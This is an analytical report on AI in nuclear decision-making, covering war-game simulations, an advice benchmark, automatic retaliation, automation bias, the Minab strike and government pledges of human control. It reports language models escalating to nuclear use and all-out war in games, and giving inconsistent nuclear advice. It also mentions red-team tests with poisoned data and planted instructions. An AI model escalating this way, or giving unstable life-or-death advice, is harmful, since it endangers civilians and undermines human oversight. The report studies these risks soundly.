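Peters took his figure of 95 percent from simulations by Kenneth Payne of King's College London. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three language models (GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash) play the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played a copy of itself once, for 21 games and 329 turns in all.

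On every turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced an intention and then chose an action that could differ from it. The options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Twelve of the games had a deadline.

Payne counts every move above a certain level as tactical nuclear use. The higher levels include threats of strategic nuclear strikes, so the 95 percent may include some games in which the models only made threats. No model chose any of the eight options for conceding or surrendering. The mildest action they chose was a return to the starting position, which made up about 7 percent of the moves.

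GPT-5.2 crossed the threshold for tactical nuclear use in 17 percent of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. The deadline was the last turn, after which a losing position became final, so the result suggests that the model took greater risks when it was about to lose. It doesn't show how the model would advise a president who had only a few minutes to decide. Payne cautions that the games with deadlines used different scenarios, which may account for some of the difference.

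All-out nuclear war occurred in three games, and Gemini chose it deliberately in one of them. In the other two, a rule that simulated accidents replaced GPT-5.2's move with a more extreme one. GPT-5.2's own choices were already severe, with a final nuclear warning in one game and an expanded nuclear campaign in the other.

### Asking for advice instead of playing a game

Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, tested something closer to decision support. Two experts in international relations wrote 151 scenarios, 76 about escalation and the rest about arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons. The researchers varied the country and the wording to produce 9,514 questions. They asked each of eight models every question five times, which gave about 380,000 answers.

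In the escalation scenarios, a model could recommend no escalation, threatening or using conventional force, or threatening or using nuclear weapons. The share of answers that recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use ranged from 8 percent for ERNIE to 23 percent for GLM, both Chinese models. Nearly all of these answers recommended a threat, and every model recommended nuclear use in less than 2 percent of its answers.

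The models often gave different answers to the same question. All five of a model's answers agreed on only 43 percent of the escalation questions. On 24 percent, the same model recommended a nuclear option in some answers and a non-nuclear option in others. A president who asked only once would not know that asking again might produce the opposite advice. Gemini was the most consistent on these questions but also recommended nuclear use most often, so a consistent model isn't necessarily cautious.

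The country being advised affected the models' recommendations more than the wording did. On average, the models recommended nuclear options in 31 percent of answers when advising North Korea and 10 percent when advising the United States. Adding sentences about a threat to the country's survival and a possible nuclear strike raised the rate by at most about 8 percentage points. Jensen and colleagues don't call the differences between countries bias, because some may reflect real differences in nuclear policy.

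Both studies tested GPT-5.2. It crossed Payne's threshold for tactical nuclear use in 64 percent of its games but recommended nuclear use in less than 2 percent of its benchmark answers. Part of the gap arises because each game had many moves. Payne's games averaged about 31, counting both players, and if each move had a 2 percent chance of being nuclear use, about 47 percent of games would include nuclear use. The rest of the gap is probably because Payne's games had an opponent and a winner, while each benchmark answer was a single piece of advice.

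Neither study can show how a leader would act on such advice, because no person received it. The benchmark has no human answers for comparison, so it can't show whether the models are more aggressive or less consistent than experts. Its fixed options also leave out steps such as consulting allies or asking for more information. When the researchers added "None of the above" to a sample of questions, the models chose it in 12 of 64 escalation answers. Payne calls his scenarios "deliberately artificial". A military system with its own instructions and data might behave differently from any of these models. Still, the two studies give good reason to distrust a single recommendation, since it can change with the set-up, the country or even a repeat of the same question.

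### The case for automatic retaliation

Some strategists would go beyond advice and automate retaliation itself. They fear decapitation, an attack that kills a country's leaders or cuts them off before they can order a response. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter, or Dead Hand, as insurance against this. Schwartz and Horowitz describe how it worked once someone had switched it on:

1. It used radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors to look for nuclear explosions on Soviet territory.
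2. If it detected one, it checked whether there was still a communications link to the Soviet leadership.
3. If the link was dead, it assumed that the leaders were too, and passed the authority to launch to a lower-level officer in a protected bunker.

Perimeter therefore kept a human in the loop, but the system had already determined two of the most important things for the officer, whether a nuclear attack had occurred and whether the leaders were still alive. The officer could not call the leaders to check. But presumably no missile would launch if the officer did nothing.

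In *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) call Perimeter "fundamentally defensive". Its best feature was that it required explosions, so a false radar or satellite warning could not set it off. Perimeter could also have made a crisis safer, because leaders who trust that retaliation will follow their deaths have less reason to launch on warning.

Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin have argued in War on the Rocks that the United States needs a "dead hand" because hypersonic missiles and stealthy cruise missiles leave too little time to respond. They are right that the time is shrinking, but delegating authority to military commanders also protects against decapitation and leaves the choice with a person. US presidents from Eisenhower to Reagan gave commanders authority to use nuclear weapons in certain circumstances, although this adds the danger that a commander might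 act without good reason. Su and colleagues think that no country yet operates a fully autonomous nuclear weapon system.

### Are automated threats more believable?

Automation might also help a country to intimidate others. A threat against a nuclear-armed opponent is hard to make convincing, because carrying it out would invite retaliation. Strategists compare the problem to a game of chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who visibly throws away the steering wheel can no longer swerve, so the other driver has to. A computer set to launch automatically might have the same effect, because the launch would not depend on a person who could back down at the last moment.

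Schwartz and Horowitz tested this idea in three experiments in Britain. Participants read about a Russian invasion of Estonia in 2030, in which Vladimir Putin first gave NATO a vague warning not to use missiles or strike aircraft against Russian forces. They then read one of two versions of an explicit nuclear threat, except for the members of Parliament (MPs), who read both. In one version Putin kept control of the launch decision, and in the other an AI system would launch automatically if it detected NATO missiles or strike aircraft.

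| Participants | Did automation make nuclear use seem more likely? | Did it make people less willing to defy the threat? |
|---|---|---|
| 800 members of the public, 2023 | Yes, by about 12 percentage points | Yes: 20% strongly opposed defying it, against 11% |
| About 1,060 members of the public, 2024, with milder wording | Yes | No statistically significant difference |
| 117 MPs, 2024 | No significant difference | Yes: support for defying it was about 9 points lower |

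Schwartz and Horowitz say in their 2026 article that automated threats were more credible, but this was true only of the public, not of the MPs. The MPs became less willing to defy the threat even though they did not think an attack was more likely. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the MPs may have felt less sure of their estimates, or thought that backing down would be easier to justify to voters. The experiments did not test either explanation, and survey answers may not predict how a government would act in a real crisis.

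The scenario also told participants that British and American intelligence had confirmed the system was on, whereas a real government might suspect a bluff or a hidden off switch. With an off switch, the leaders making the threat would still have to choose whether to let the launch happen, so the threat would be little more believable than before. Without one, they couldn't correct a mistake, such as a sensor confusing an airliner with a strike aircraft.

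Nobody could undo a nuclear strike, whereas people can often repair the damage when automated systems make mistakes in other fields. In the "flash crash" of 2010, automated trading wiped about a trillion dollars off the US stock market within minutes, but the market later recovered.

Even a very reliable system could add more risk than it removed. If automatic retaliation had a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of launching by mistake, the chance of at least one mistaken launch over 50 years would be about 5 percent. If the yearly chance of a decapitating attack was already below 1 in 1,000, the system would create more risk of nuclear war than it could prevent, even if it deterred every such attack.

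Nobody knows either probability. Switching the system on only in a crisis would expose a country to mistakes for less time, but a crisis is also when conventional bombing or a cyberattack is most likely to cut the link to its leaders. With Perimeter, an officer who suspected that this was why the link had failed could still have decided not to launch. A fully automatic system would remove that last chance to stop a mistaken launch.

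## Do people still judge for themselves when a machine advises them?

People who check a machine's output can trust it too much or too little. Automation bias is relying on the output more than its reliability warrants. For example, a missile-warning crew might report an attack because the software indicated one, even though the radars showed nothing. Algorithm aversion is rejecting the output even when it is more reliable than one's own judgment, so a crew might dismiss a real attack that the software had detected.

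Automation bias can lead people to act on a machine's wrong advice (an error of commission) or fail to act because the machine raised no alarm (an error of omission). Errors of omission are harder to notice because nothing appears on the screen to question.

No published experiment seems to have tested how nuclear warning crews respond to advice from AI. The closest evidence comes from experiments in which civilians and cadets identified aircraft, and from mistakes in conventional wars.

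### Why a more accurate machine can be harder to correct

People may check a machine less carefully when it is nearly always right. Kahn and colleagues cite David Lyell and Enrico Coiera's 2016 review of experiments, which found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with an aid that was always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied.

Suppose an aid makes 100 mistakes in 1,000 cases. Its operator is used to mistakes and catches 80, so 20 get through. A better aid makes only 10 mistakes, but its operator has almost stopped checking and catches one, so nine get through. The better aid is still safer overall, but an engineer who assumed that the operator would go on catching 80 percent would expect only two to get through. The engineer might then let the software send alerts further up the chain, on the grounds that an officer will check them.

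Missile-warning crews constantly practice doubting the computer, because nearly all the events they see are false alarms. Software that filtered out most of these false alarms would give crews less practice.

### An experiment with 9,000 people

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), Horowitz and Kahn reported the largest test of these biases in a military setting. In 2022 they asked 9,000 adults in the United States, Russia, China, France, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Sweden and Britain to decide whether aircraft in pictures belonged to their own country or to an enemy. Participants had to compare the taper of the wings and the shapes of the wing tips and tail.

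Each person did five practice rounds with no time limit and immediate feedback, then ten test rounds. In the test rounds they had 10 or 7 seconds to answer, and the pictures partly or completely hid some features. After most first answers, participants received a recommendation from what the researchers described as either an AI algorithm or a human analyst. The researchers also said that the adviser had "undergone extensive testing and training" or was still going through it. Chance determined whether the advice was right. Participants could then keep or change their answer. In one of the nine conditions they received no advice and could not change their answer.

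Participants changed their answer in 23 percent of the rounds with advice. Those with a moderate amount of knowledge and experience of AI were the most likely to change it after AI advice. A statistical model estimated the rate at 20 percent for people with the least knowledge and experience, up to 25 percent for those in the middle, and 16 percent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this with the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overrate their understanding of it.

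Changing an answer is not necessarily a mistake, though. About half the advice was right, and the original paper does not give an overall rate for following wrong advice. Participants averaged only 2.65 correct answers out of five in practice, compared with 2.5 expected from guessing. Someone who can barely do a task has good reason to listen to an adviser they are told has extensive training, so some of the apparent over-reliance may have been a sensible response to a misleading description.

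The results are also less specific to machines than the paper's title suggests. When people were told the adviser had been extensively tested, they changed their answers most often for a human analyst. They preferred the AI only when told the adviser was still in training.

### The same test at West Point

In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment with 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point and published the results in 2026. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the original experiment who were 25 or younger and had attended university. Their paper reports several rates that are easy to confuse because each covers a different set of rounds.

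| What the rate measures | Rounds counted | Cadets | Young public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed answer after advice | All rounds with human or AI advice | 14% | 23% |
| Followed wrong AI advice | Easier rounds with AI advice, right or wrong | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Followed wrong AI advice, as estimated by a statistical model | Easier rounds in which the AI was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Changed answer, in a separate comparison | Not stated | 6.5% | 11.6% |

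The third row is the best guide to how often wrong advice misled people, but it includes rounds in which a participant had already made the same mistake as the AI and so was not misled by it. If first answers were as accurate as in the practice rounds (77 percent for cadets, 52 percent for the public), cadets abandoned about 11 percent of their correct answers after wrong advice, and the public about 35 percent. These estimates are rough because the practice rounds were easier.

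Kahn and colleagues also report that cadets showed algorithm aversion in 44.4 percent of the easier rounds with AI advice and the public in 45.1 percent, and conclude that people reject correct advice far more often than they follow wrong advice. Those figures look inflated because they seem to include people who had already answered correctly and kept their answer, and so agreed with the AI. The researchers meant to count only rounds in which the AI contradicted the first answer. But they counted 516 rounds for the cadets, which is nearly every easier round with AI advice, since 236 cadets with five easier rounds each, four-ninths of them with AI advice, would produce about 524.

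The cadets were clearly harder to mislead, but the reason is less clear. The researchers suggest that military education and training with AI helped, but acknowledge that they cannot prove it. Their model gives some reason for doubt, because knowledge of AI, trust in it and practice scores did not predict whether someone followed wrong advice, and only membership in the West Point group did.

Other differences could matter. The cadets were volunteers from one American academy, while the public sample came from nine countries. The two surveys were three years apart, and many people became familiar with chatbots in that time. The researchers reply that recognising an aircraft does not depend on knowing about technology. That addresses people's skill at the task, but their willingness to trust AI may still have changed.

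The task was also simple, and no lives depended on the answers. Because participants could change an answer only after receiving advice, the experiment measured errors of commission but not errors of omission. It gives some reason to hope that officers can resist bad advice, but its percentages cannot be used to predict how a nuclear warning crew would behave.

### Two shootdowns with opposite mistakes

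During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American Patriot missile crews shot down two friendly aircraft after their systems misidentified them and the operators followed the systems. One battery's system classified a British Tornado as a missile homing in on its radar, and the crew fired, killing both airmen. Another battery's system mistook a US Navy jet for a ballistic missile, and the crew shot it down, killing the pilot.

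Horowitz and Kahn describe these Patriot accidents as a cascade of human and machine failures. The tracking and the system for telling friend from foe both failed, and established practice favoured the automated settings. An operator who follows the rules is not necessarily biased. Kahn and colleagues point out that the organisation is at fault if its procedures require people to trust software more than its accuracy warrants. Teaching individual operators to be more sceptical would not correct that.

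In July 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 during a battle with Iranian boats, killing all 290 people on the airliner. Kahn and colleagues treat this as a case of algorithm aversion. They say the ship's Aegis combat system correctly identified a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, relied on their own wrong judgment instead.

The crew acted against correct data, but the US Navy's investigation suggests that some of them may have misread it without distrusting Aegis. The system had recorded the aircraft climbing and sending a civilian identification signal, while crew members reported that it was descending towards the ship. Greater trust in Aegis would not have helped a sailor who believed he was reporting what it displayed.

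### What happened at Minab

On February 28, 2026, the first day of the US war with Iran, American missiles hit an elementary school in the southern Iranian city of Minab. Airwars (2026), a group that investigates civilian deaths in war, counts at least 157 people killed, most of them children. The site had once been part of a military compound. By 2026 the school was walled off from the compound and had its own entrances and a playground.

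Few official findings about the Iran school strike are public. In October, advisers to the defence secretary planned to hold back the Pentagon's internal report until after the November midterm elections at the earliest, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* reports that a UN-backed fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe the strike was a war crime. Most of what is known about AI's role comes from officials who spoke anonymously to journalists.

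The error reportedly began with old data. *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* (The New Indian Express, 2026) reports that an intelligence analyst noticed changes at the school site in 2019 but recorded them in a system not connected to the main targeting database. The database went on listing the school as a military facility. A CNN report carried by KEYT says senior commanders bypassed database warnings that intelligence on possible targets was badly out of date. Two of CNN's sources said the commanders did so for "expediency".

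Human review was also limited. The United States struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Maven, the Pentagon's targeting software, helped staff cut much of the work of preparing target lists to minutes, according to Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*, which summarises a Bloomberg investigation. Nobody from the Pentagon's civilian-harm teams, whose staff had been cut, reviewed the site.

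The main allegation about AI is that some staff at US Central Command expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence. Palantir, which makes Maven, says it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding flaws in it, and that no evidence shows its software was at fault. If the officials who made the allegation are right, staff made an error of omission by taking the absence of a warning as a sign that the intelligence was sound.

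Sources in an earlier Semafor report, *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, blamed people and outdated information. The two accounts are compatible. People created the wrong record and failed to correct it, and others may then have relied on software to catch the mistake. If CNN's sources are also right, staff trusted one system to warn them while commanders set aside warnings from another. The commanders' reported motive was haste, so "algorithm aversion" doesn't quite describe what they did.

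Reports also differ on what the language model Claude did. The New York Times (2026) reported in March that Claude worked with Maven to identify points of interest but did not directly create targets. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* says Claude, working inside Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. Neither report establishes that Claude suggested the school. Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads Central Command, has said people kept final authority over what to attack.

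Public evidence has not yet established whether software proposed or ranked the school as a target, how long anyone examined it, or whether the person who approved the strike saw a warning. In a July letter, the Office of Senator Kaine (2026) asked the Pentagon why the school had stayed on the target list for years after an analyst raised concerns, and what procedure exists for reviewing a target after someone questions it. The answers would help show whether AI contributed to the strike or only failed to prevent it.

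### What carries over to nuclear warning?

Agahi presents Minab as evidence of what can happen when people rely on AI assessments without verifying the intelligence behind them. The comparison fits nuclear target lists better than missile warning, because a target list can contain an entry that nobody has checked for years, while missile-warning crews judge fresh data about moving objects. The Patriot crews also judged fresh data about moving objects, so their mistakes are the closer parallel to missile warning.

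All three cases involve time pressure. A warning crew has minutes, while people in the experiments had 7 or 10 seconds, but the crew has to judge a possible attack on a whole country rather than a single picture. In the nine-country experiment, people changed their answers about 3 percentage points more often in the harder rounds. Those rounds had both greater time pressure and more obscured pictures, so we can't separate the effect of time pressure.

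Every past warning of a large nuclear attack has been false, so a crew in peacetime has good reason to doubt the next one, as Petrov did. This counts against Scharre's worry that years of reliable service in peacetime would make people trust a warning system too much. But crews are less likely to doubt a warning in a crisis. The Vincennes crew were already fighting and expected an attack, so they mistook an airliner for an attacking aircraft.

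Several people assess an American warning before the president decides. Suppose each of three officers has a 20 percent chance of accepting a false alarm. If they judge independently, the chance that all three accept it is 0.8 percent. If two of them rely on the officer who spoke first, it remains 20 percent. In the cadet study, neither cadets nor the young public treated AI advice significantly differently from a human analyst's. An officer who repeats a machine's mistake could therefore be as persuasive as the machine, and listeners might not know that the judgment came from a machine. Both experiments tested people one at a time, so they cannot show whether a group would correct such a mistake or spread it.

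Unlike warning crews, presidents rarely practise their task. Horowitz and Kahn estimated that people with the least familiarity with AI changed their answers after AI advice 19 percent of the time. The rate rose to 29 percent at moderate familiarity and fell to 22 percent among the most familiar. A leader who has heard a great deal about AI but has never watched a warning system fail might switch at close to the 29 percent rate.

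Earlier research cited by Horowitz and Kahn suggests that people trust algorithms less as a decision becomes more serious, so a leader could be less inclined to trust an AI's warning of a nuclear attack. But a leader whose forces might not survive an attack has more to lose by doubting a real warning, and so has more reason to accept a warning that could be false.

### What training and design can improve

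A 2025 review cited by Kahn and colleagues found that the most effective interfaces encourage users to question a machine's output and verify it independently. Explanations that are too simple, or that take a lot of mental effort to follow, can make misplaced trust more likely, especially among people who know little about AI. A warning crew may therefore benefit more from direct access to the radar data than from a fluent explanation of why the software raised an alert.

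Another way to protect independent judgment is to ask people for their answer before showing them the advice. Both aircraft experiments did this and then reminded participants of their first answer. Since everyone answered first, the experiments cannot show how much doing so helped. Operators who see the software's label before forming their own view might do worse than these participants.

Information about testing helps only people who pay attention to it, and the cadets did so more than the young public. Cadets changed their answers 8.5 percent of the time when the adviser had been extensively tested and 4.6 percent when it was still in testing. The young public changed theirs 11.7 and 11.4 percent of the time. The base for these percentages is not stated. The cadets' caution was sensible, but it could not lead them to better advice because the researchers made both kinds of adviser equally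 unreliable. A real label would need to reflect how the system had performed under conditions like those the crew faced.

People who are skilled at the task may also be less easily swayed by AI advice. In the nine-country experiment, participants with perfect practice scores changed their answers after AI advice 18 percent of the time, compared with more than 25 percent for those who got every practice round wrong. Knowledge of AI seemed to help weaker participants choose which advice to take. When those with low practice scores and little AI background switched between a right and a wrong answer, the switch corrected a mistake only about half the time. Among those with the most AI background, the figure was nearly 70 percent. These groups already differed in skill or knowledge, so the results do not prove that training would have the same effect.

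Crew members on the Vincennes had to compare successive altitude readings to work out whether the aircraft was climbing or descending, which is easy to get wrong under stress. A more basic design, a display that plainly showed the direction, would have removed that step without requiring anyone to trust a machine's conclusion.

After Minab, Palantir added tools to Maven that re-examine intelligence for reasons to disqualify a target. A person familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the tools had already found some anomalies. The tools could catch another outdated record, but they could also encourage staff to assume that any target without a flag is safe to strike. If Maven showed the date of the last human check beside every target, it would be harder for staff to mistake the absence of a flag for a review.

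## What have governments promised, and what would keep the decision human?

At least five of the nine nuclear-armed states (the United States, Britain, France, China and India) have publicly endorsed the principle that people should decide whether to use nuclear weapons. Most of their statements cover that final decision but not the warnings, target lists and recommendations that shape it.

### What each government has said

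In a joint paper to the United Nations in 2022, the United States, Britain and France made the broadest promise, which Jack Shanahan quotes in his article for the Arms Control Association. They promised to keep "human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions about using nuclear weapons. The United States made almost the same promise on its own that year. The joint paper doesn't mention AI, so the promise presumably applies to any technology, but the governments didn't explain which actions they considered critical. Shanahan adds that the State Department used the same language in a draft declaration on responsible military AI, but the final version didn't mention nuclear weapons.

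Congress later adopted a narrower principle in the defence act for fiscal year 2025. Under the act's statement of policy, carrying out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons must still require "positive human actions", whatever AI the military adopts (quoted in the Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons*). That would rule out software that launches missiles by itself, but it doesn't cover the information a president relies on. In June 2026 Senator Mark Kelly introduced two bills meant to preserve human judgment and accountability as the military adopts AI. Congress had passed neither by late November, according to Frudd (2026), in *Bessent*.

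China's clearest commitment dates from November 2024, when Xi Jinping and President Joe Biden affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" (quoted in Lonergan, *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, 2026). This wording would allow AI anywhere in the command system as long as a person made the decision, so the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) overstates the commitment when it describes it as an agreement to keep AI out of nuclear command and control.

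In November 2026, after Donald Trump met Xi in Shenzhen, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced what sounded like a much wider agreement, that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions" made by AI, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that neither government put this in a written statement. China's state news agency reported only that Xi wanted the two countries to "ensure that AI remains under human control", according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). Until the governments publish a text, the 2024 wording is better evidence of what China has accepted.

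Speaking for India at the UN on October 19, 2026, member of Parliament Manish Tewari endorsed the principle that "the decision to use nuclear weapons should be taken by humans", according to News India Times' *India Pushes For "Human-in-the-Loop" AI Controls and Legal No-First-Use Pledges* (2026). Pakistan warned in UN debates that month that using AI to identify targets without human control could make existing problems worse. According to PressAfrik's *Guerre numérique et IA militaire*, the warning was about military AI in general, so it is not a promise about Pakistan's nuclear weapons.

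Russia, the United States and China jointly declared in November 2026 that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". The three also promised to discuss nuclear risks but set no timetable, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). Accounts of the declaration mention no rule about AI in nuclear command. Israel does not officially acknowledge having nuclear weapons, which makes it hard for its government to promise anything about how it would use them.

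By contrast, North Korea's 2022 law on its nuclear forces provides for a nuclear strike "automatically and immediately" if an enemy attack endangers the command system. The law does not specify whether a computer would launch the missiles or officers would follow orders they already had.

### What the United Nations has asked for

On December 1, 2025, the UN General Assembly voted 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions, to demand that states keep "human control and oversight" over their nuclear command, control and communications systems, including those that use AI. The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025) lists the United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea among the opponents. *Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear Nexus* (2026), from the Singapore research institute RSIS, reports that every nuclear weapon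 state either opposed the resolution or abstained.

Britain, France and the United States had already promised human control when they voted against the resolution, so a vote against it doesn't show that a government wants machines to launch missiles. The Assembly asked for human control over the whole command system, well beyond the final decision. Assembly resolutions are not legally binding, so even the states that voted for this one took on no enforceable duty.

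American opposition to UN work on military AI has grown. In a 2024 committee vote, only Russia and North Korea opposed a broader resolution on the subject, according to the United Nations' *Fourteen New Drafts, Including on Implications of Artificial Intelligence in Military Domain*. The United States voted against its successor in 2025, and in October 2026 American diplomats argued that the UN was the wrong place to discuss military AI.

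Governments could also have made commitments on AI through the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which five nuclear powers have agreed to pursue disarmament. Its members usually hold a review conference every five years and adopt a final document only by consensus. The 2026 conference ended in May without a final document, according to Jiji Press' *U.N. Panel Adopts Japan-Led Nuke Abolition Resolution* (2026), so it produced no agreed commitments on AI or any other subject.

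Members of the treaty banning nuclear weapons warned at its first review conference, in December 2026, that AI in nuclear command and early warning increases the danger, and they called on nuclear-armed states to keep people in control. None of the nine nuclear-armed states attended, according to *ఏఐ చేతికి అణు బాంబులు.. 75 దేశాల ఆందోళన!*, a report in the Indian newspaper Sakshi.

### What the promises leave open

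The table compares what the main statements cover.

| Statement | The decision to use nuclear weapons | Carrying out the order | Warning, targeting and advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, Britain and France, 2022 | Yes | Yes | Only actions "critical to informing" the decision |
| Principle in the US defence act for 2025 | Not directly | Yes | No |
| United States and China, 2024 | Yes | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
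| UN resolution, 2025 | Yes | Yes | Yes, where they are part of the command system |
| India, 2026 | Yes | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |

If software classified a missile attack, ranked the targets for retaliation and recommended one option, a president's approval after two minutes would satisfy the 2024 understanding and India's principle. The process would probably break the 2022 promise unless people also had a real role in assessing the attack and preparing the options. Governments haven't agreed on what human control requires, so each could claim to have kept its promises.

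In Inter Press Service's *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Decision-Making* (2026), SIPRI researcher Vladislav Chernavskikh suggests that nuclear-armed states formally recognise the principle and then spell out what it means for nuclear weapons. He says this could be one of the first steps towards reducing the risk. A useful text would have to list functions, such as declaring that an attack is under way or adding a target to a strike plan, and specify what a person must do in each.

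### Does the US–China AI channel cover nuclear systems?

In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to hold regular talks on AI and set up a "bilateral communication channel" for AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements, which are nearly identical except that the Trump administration calls AI "super intelligence". The passages that set up the talks and the channel do not mention nuclear weapons, so it is unclear whether nuclear systems are included.

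Experts interviewed for VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* mostly expect the channel to deal with other problems. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thinks a likely reason for a call is an AI agent breaking into computers in the other country. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution says that if an incident affected nuclear command, both countries' leaders should hear about it quickly. Triolo notes that each government would first need a way to learn of serious incidents from its own companies, and that the two would have to agree on how serious an incident must be to warrant a warning.

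Even a narrow communication channel could help in a nuclear crisis. If an American AI agent broke into a Chinese military network by mistake, a quick call might keep Chinese leaders from treating the intrusion as the start of an attack on their nuclear command system. They would still have to decide whether to believe the explanation, because a real attacker would also have reason to call it an accident.

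Sisson and Fudan University's Tianjiao Jiang have proposed more specific rules, reported in The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*. Under Sisson's proposal, only people could start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other side's nuclear command system. Jiang would ban AI from deciding by itself to use nuclear weapons or attack nuclear command systems, establish a shared definition of "meaningful human control", and set up a military hotline for AI incidents. Neither government has endorsed these ideas.

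### Safeguards and the failures they address

A promise to keep a person in charge does little unless the person can recognise a bad warning and has time to reject it. The next table lists the main safeguards that could help.

| Safeguard | Failure it should prevent | Main cost | Could a rival verify it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A warning path without AI | One faulty model misreads every sensor | Running and staffing two systems | Hardly, because the software is secret |
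| Visible uncertainty and data sources | A crew or leader mistakes a guess for a fact | More to read in a few minutes | No |
| Testing against deception | An opponent fools the software | Expert testers and slower adoption | No, and full results would reveal weaknesses |
| Limits by risk level | A tool spreads to a use nobody tested | Giving up some speed or accuracy | Only the published rules |
| Fail-safe reviews | Faults where systems meet, which no single office owns | Giving independent reviewers access to secrets | That a review took place, but not all it found |
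| Drills with wrong advice | Crews stop checking the software | Training time, and perhaps too much distrust | Partly, by observing an exercise |
| A posture that allows more time | Leaders act on a false alarm before anyone can disprove it | Possible loss of weapons that waited | Partly, if the change is physical |

A warning path without AI would use conventional software to process data from at least one kind of sensor. Its crew would report their assessment before seeing the AI's. This arrangement would protect against the shared errors described earlier and keep warnings coming if the AI failed or operators had to switch it off after a cyberattack. Crews would need regular shifts on the conventional system, because they would be unlikely to run it well in an emergency if they never used it.

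A display can mislead a crew even if everything on it is true. "No radar detection" might mean that any missiles are still below the radar's horizon, as real ones would have been when Petrov received his warning, or that the radar has searched the right part of the sky and found nothing. Only the second is strong evidence of a false alarm, so the display should distinguish between them. It should also show which sensors support the assessment and whether anyone has tested the software under similar conditions.

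Leaders need a shorter version of the same information. Shanahan argues that they must know what role, if any, AI played in the intelligence and recommendations they receive. For example, a president could learn from a single line, in seconds, that software had classified a launch and that no person had yet checked the result against radar.

Crews could learn to question the software by practising with advice that is sometimes wrong. If the software made one mistake in every 1,000 recommendations and an operator handled 200 a year, the operator would see a real mistake about once every five years. In training, instructors could give each of 20 operators ten wrong recommendations a year. From the 200 results, they could also estimate the unit's rate of catching errors to within about 6 percentage points, if that rate were around 80 percent.

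The drills should include plenty of correct advice too, or crews might learn to reject all of it. They should also run on equipment with no connection to the live warning system, to avoid repeating the false alarm of 1979.

### The Federation's plan for testing

The Federation of American Scientists published a policy memo proposing a standard way to assess AI before the United States uses it with nuclear weapons. The memo identifies three problems to test for:

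1. **False output stated confidently.** Testers would measure how often a model makes things up under a wide range of realistic conditions. Public tests would not be enough, because a model might behave differently with the secret military data it would use in service.
2. **Too much trust from operators.** Testers would watch people use the system when they were tired, distracted or under pressure.
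3. **Attacks on the software.** Testers would play the part of an enemy. They might try poisoned training data, hidden flaws in the code or instructions planted in the text a language model reads, and study how both the software and its operators responded.

The second test is especially valuable because a demonstration with rested staff can be badly misleading. If rested operators miss 10 percent of the software's errors and exhausted ones miss 40 percent, exhausted operators would miss four times as many errors as the demonstration suggested.

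The first and third tests need different methods. To be 95 percent confident that software makes fewer than one serious error in 1,000 cases, testers would need to see none in about 3,000 representative cases. Even then, they would have little evidence that the software can withstand deception, because an enemy looks for the one kind of decoy or interference that works. Testers therefore need to search for failures deliberately, and if they find none, an enemy who is better at searching may still find one.

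The memo proposes stricter oversight where a failure could lead to escalation or weaken deterrence. It rates modelling how warheads age as a lower-risk use, although a poorly protected model could leak secret weapons data. It rates early warning and decision support as much higher-risk. The Federation's 2025 workshop had placed early warning among the low-stakes uses, so even within one organisation it isn't obvious which level a use belongs to.

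Limits on AI could depend on the level of risk. Planners might use AI freely for maintenance schedules, use it for warning only alongside a path without AI, and not use it at all to recommend a nuclear response. The limits would have to apply to a system's output as well as to the system itself, so that a summary from a less strictly tested model could not end up in a nuclear briefing.

Five organisations would write the assessment rules together: the Pentagon's policy office, its nuclear deterrence office, Strategic Command, DARPA and the National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains the warheads. Strategic Command and the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office would apply them. The Federation also wants DARPA and the AI office to join the Nuclear Weapons Council, a senior group that coordinates the country's nuclear programmes but has no members who specialise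 in AI.

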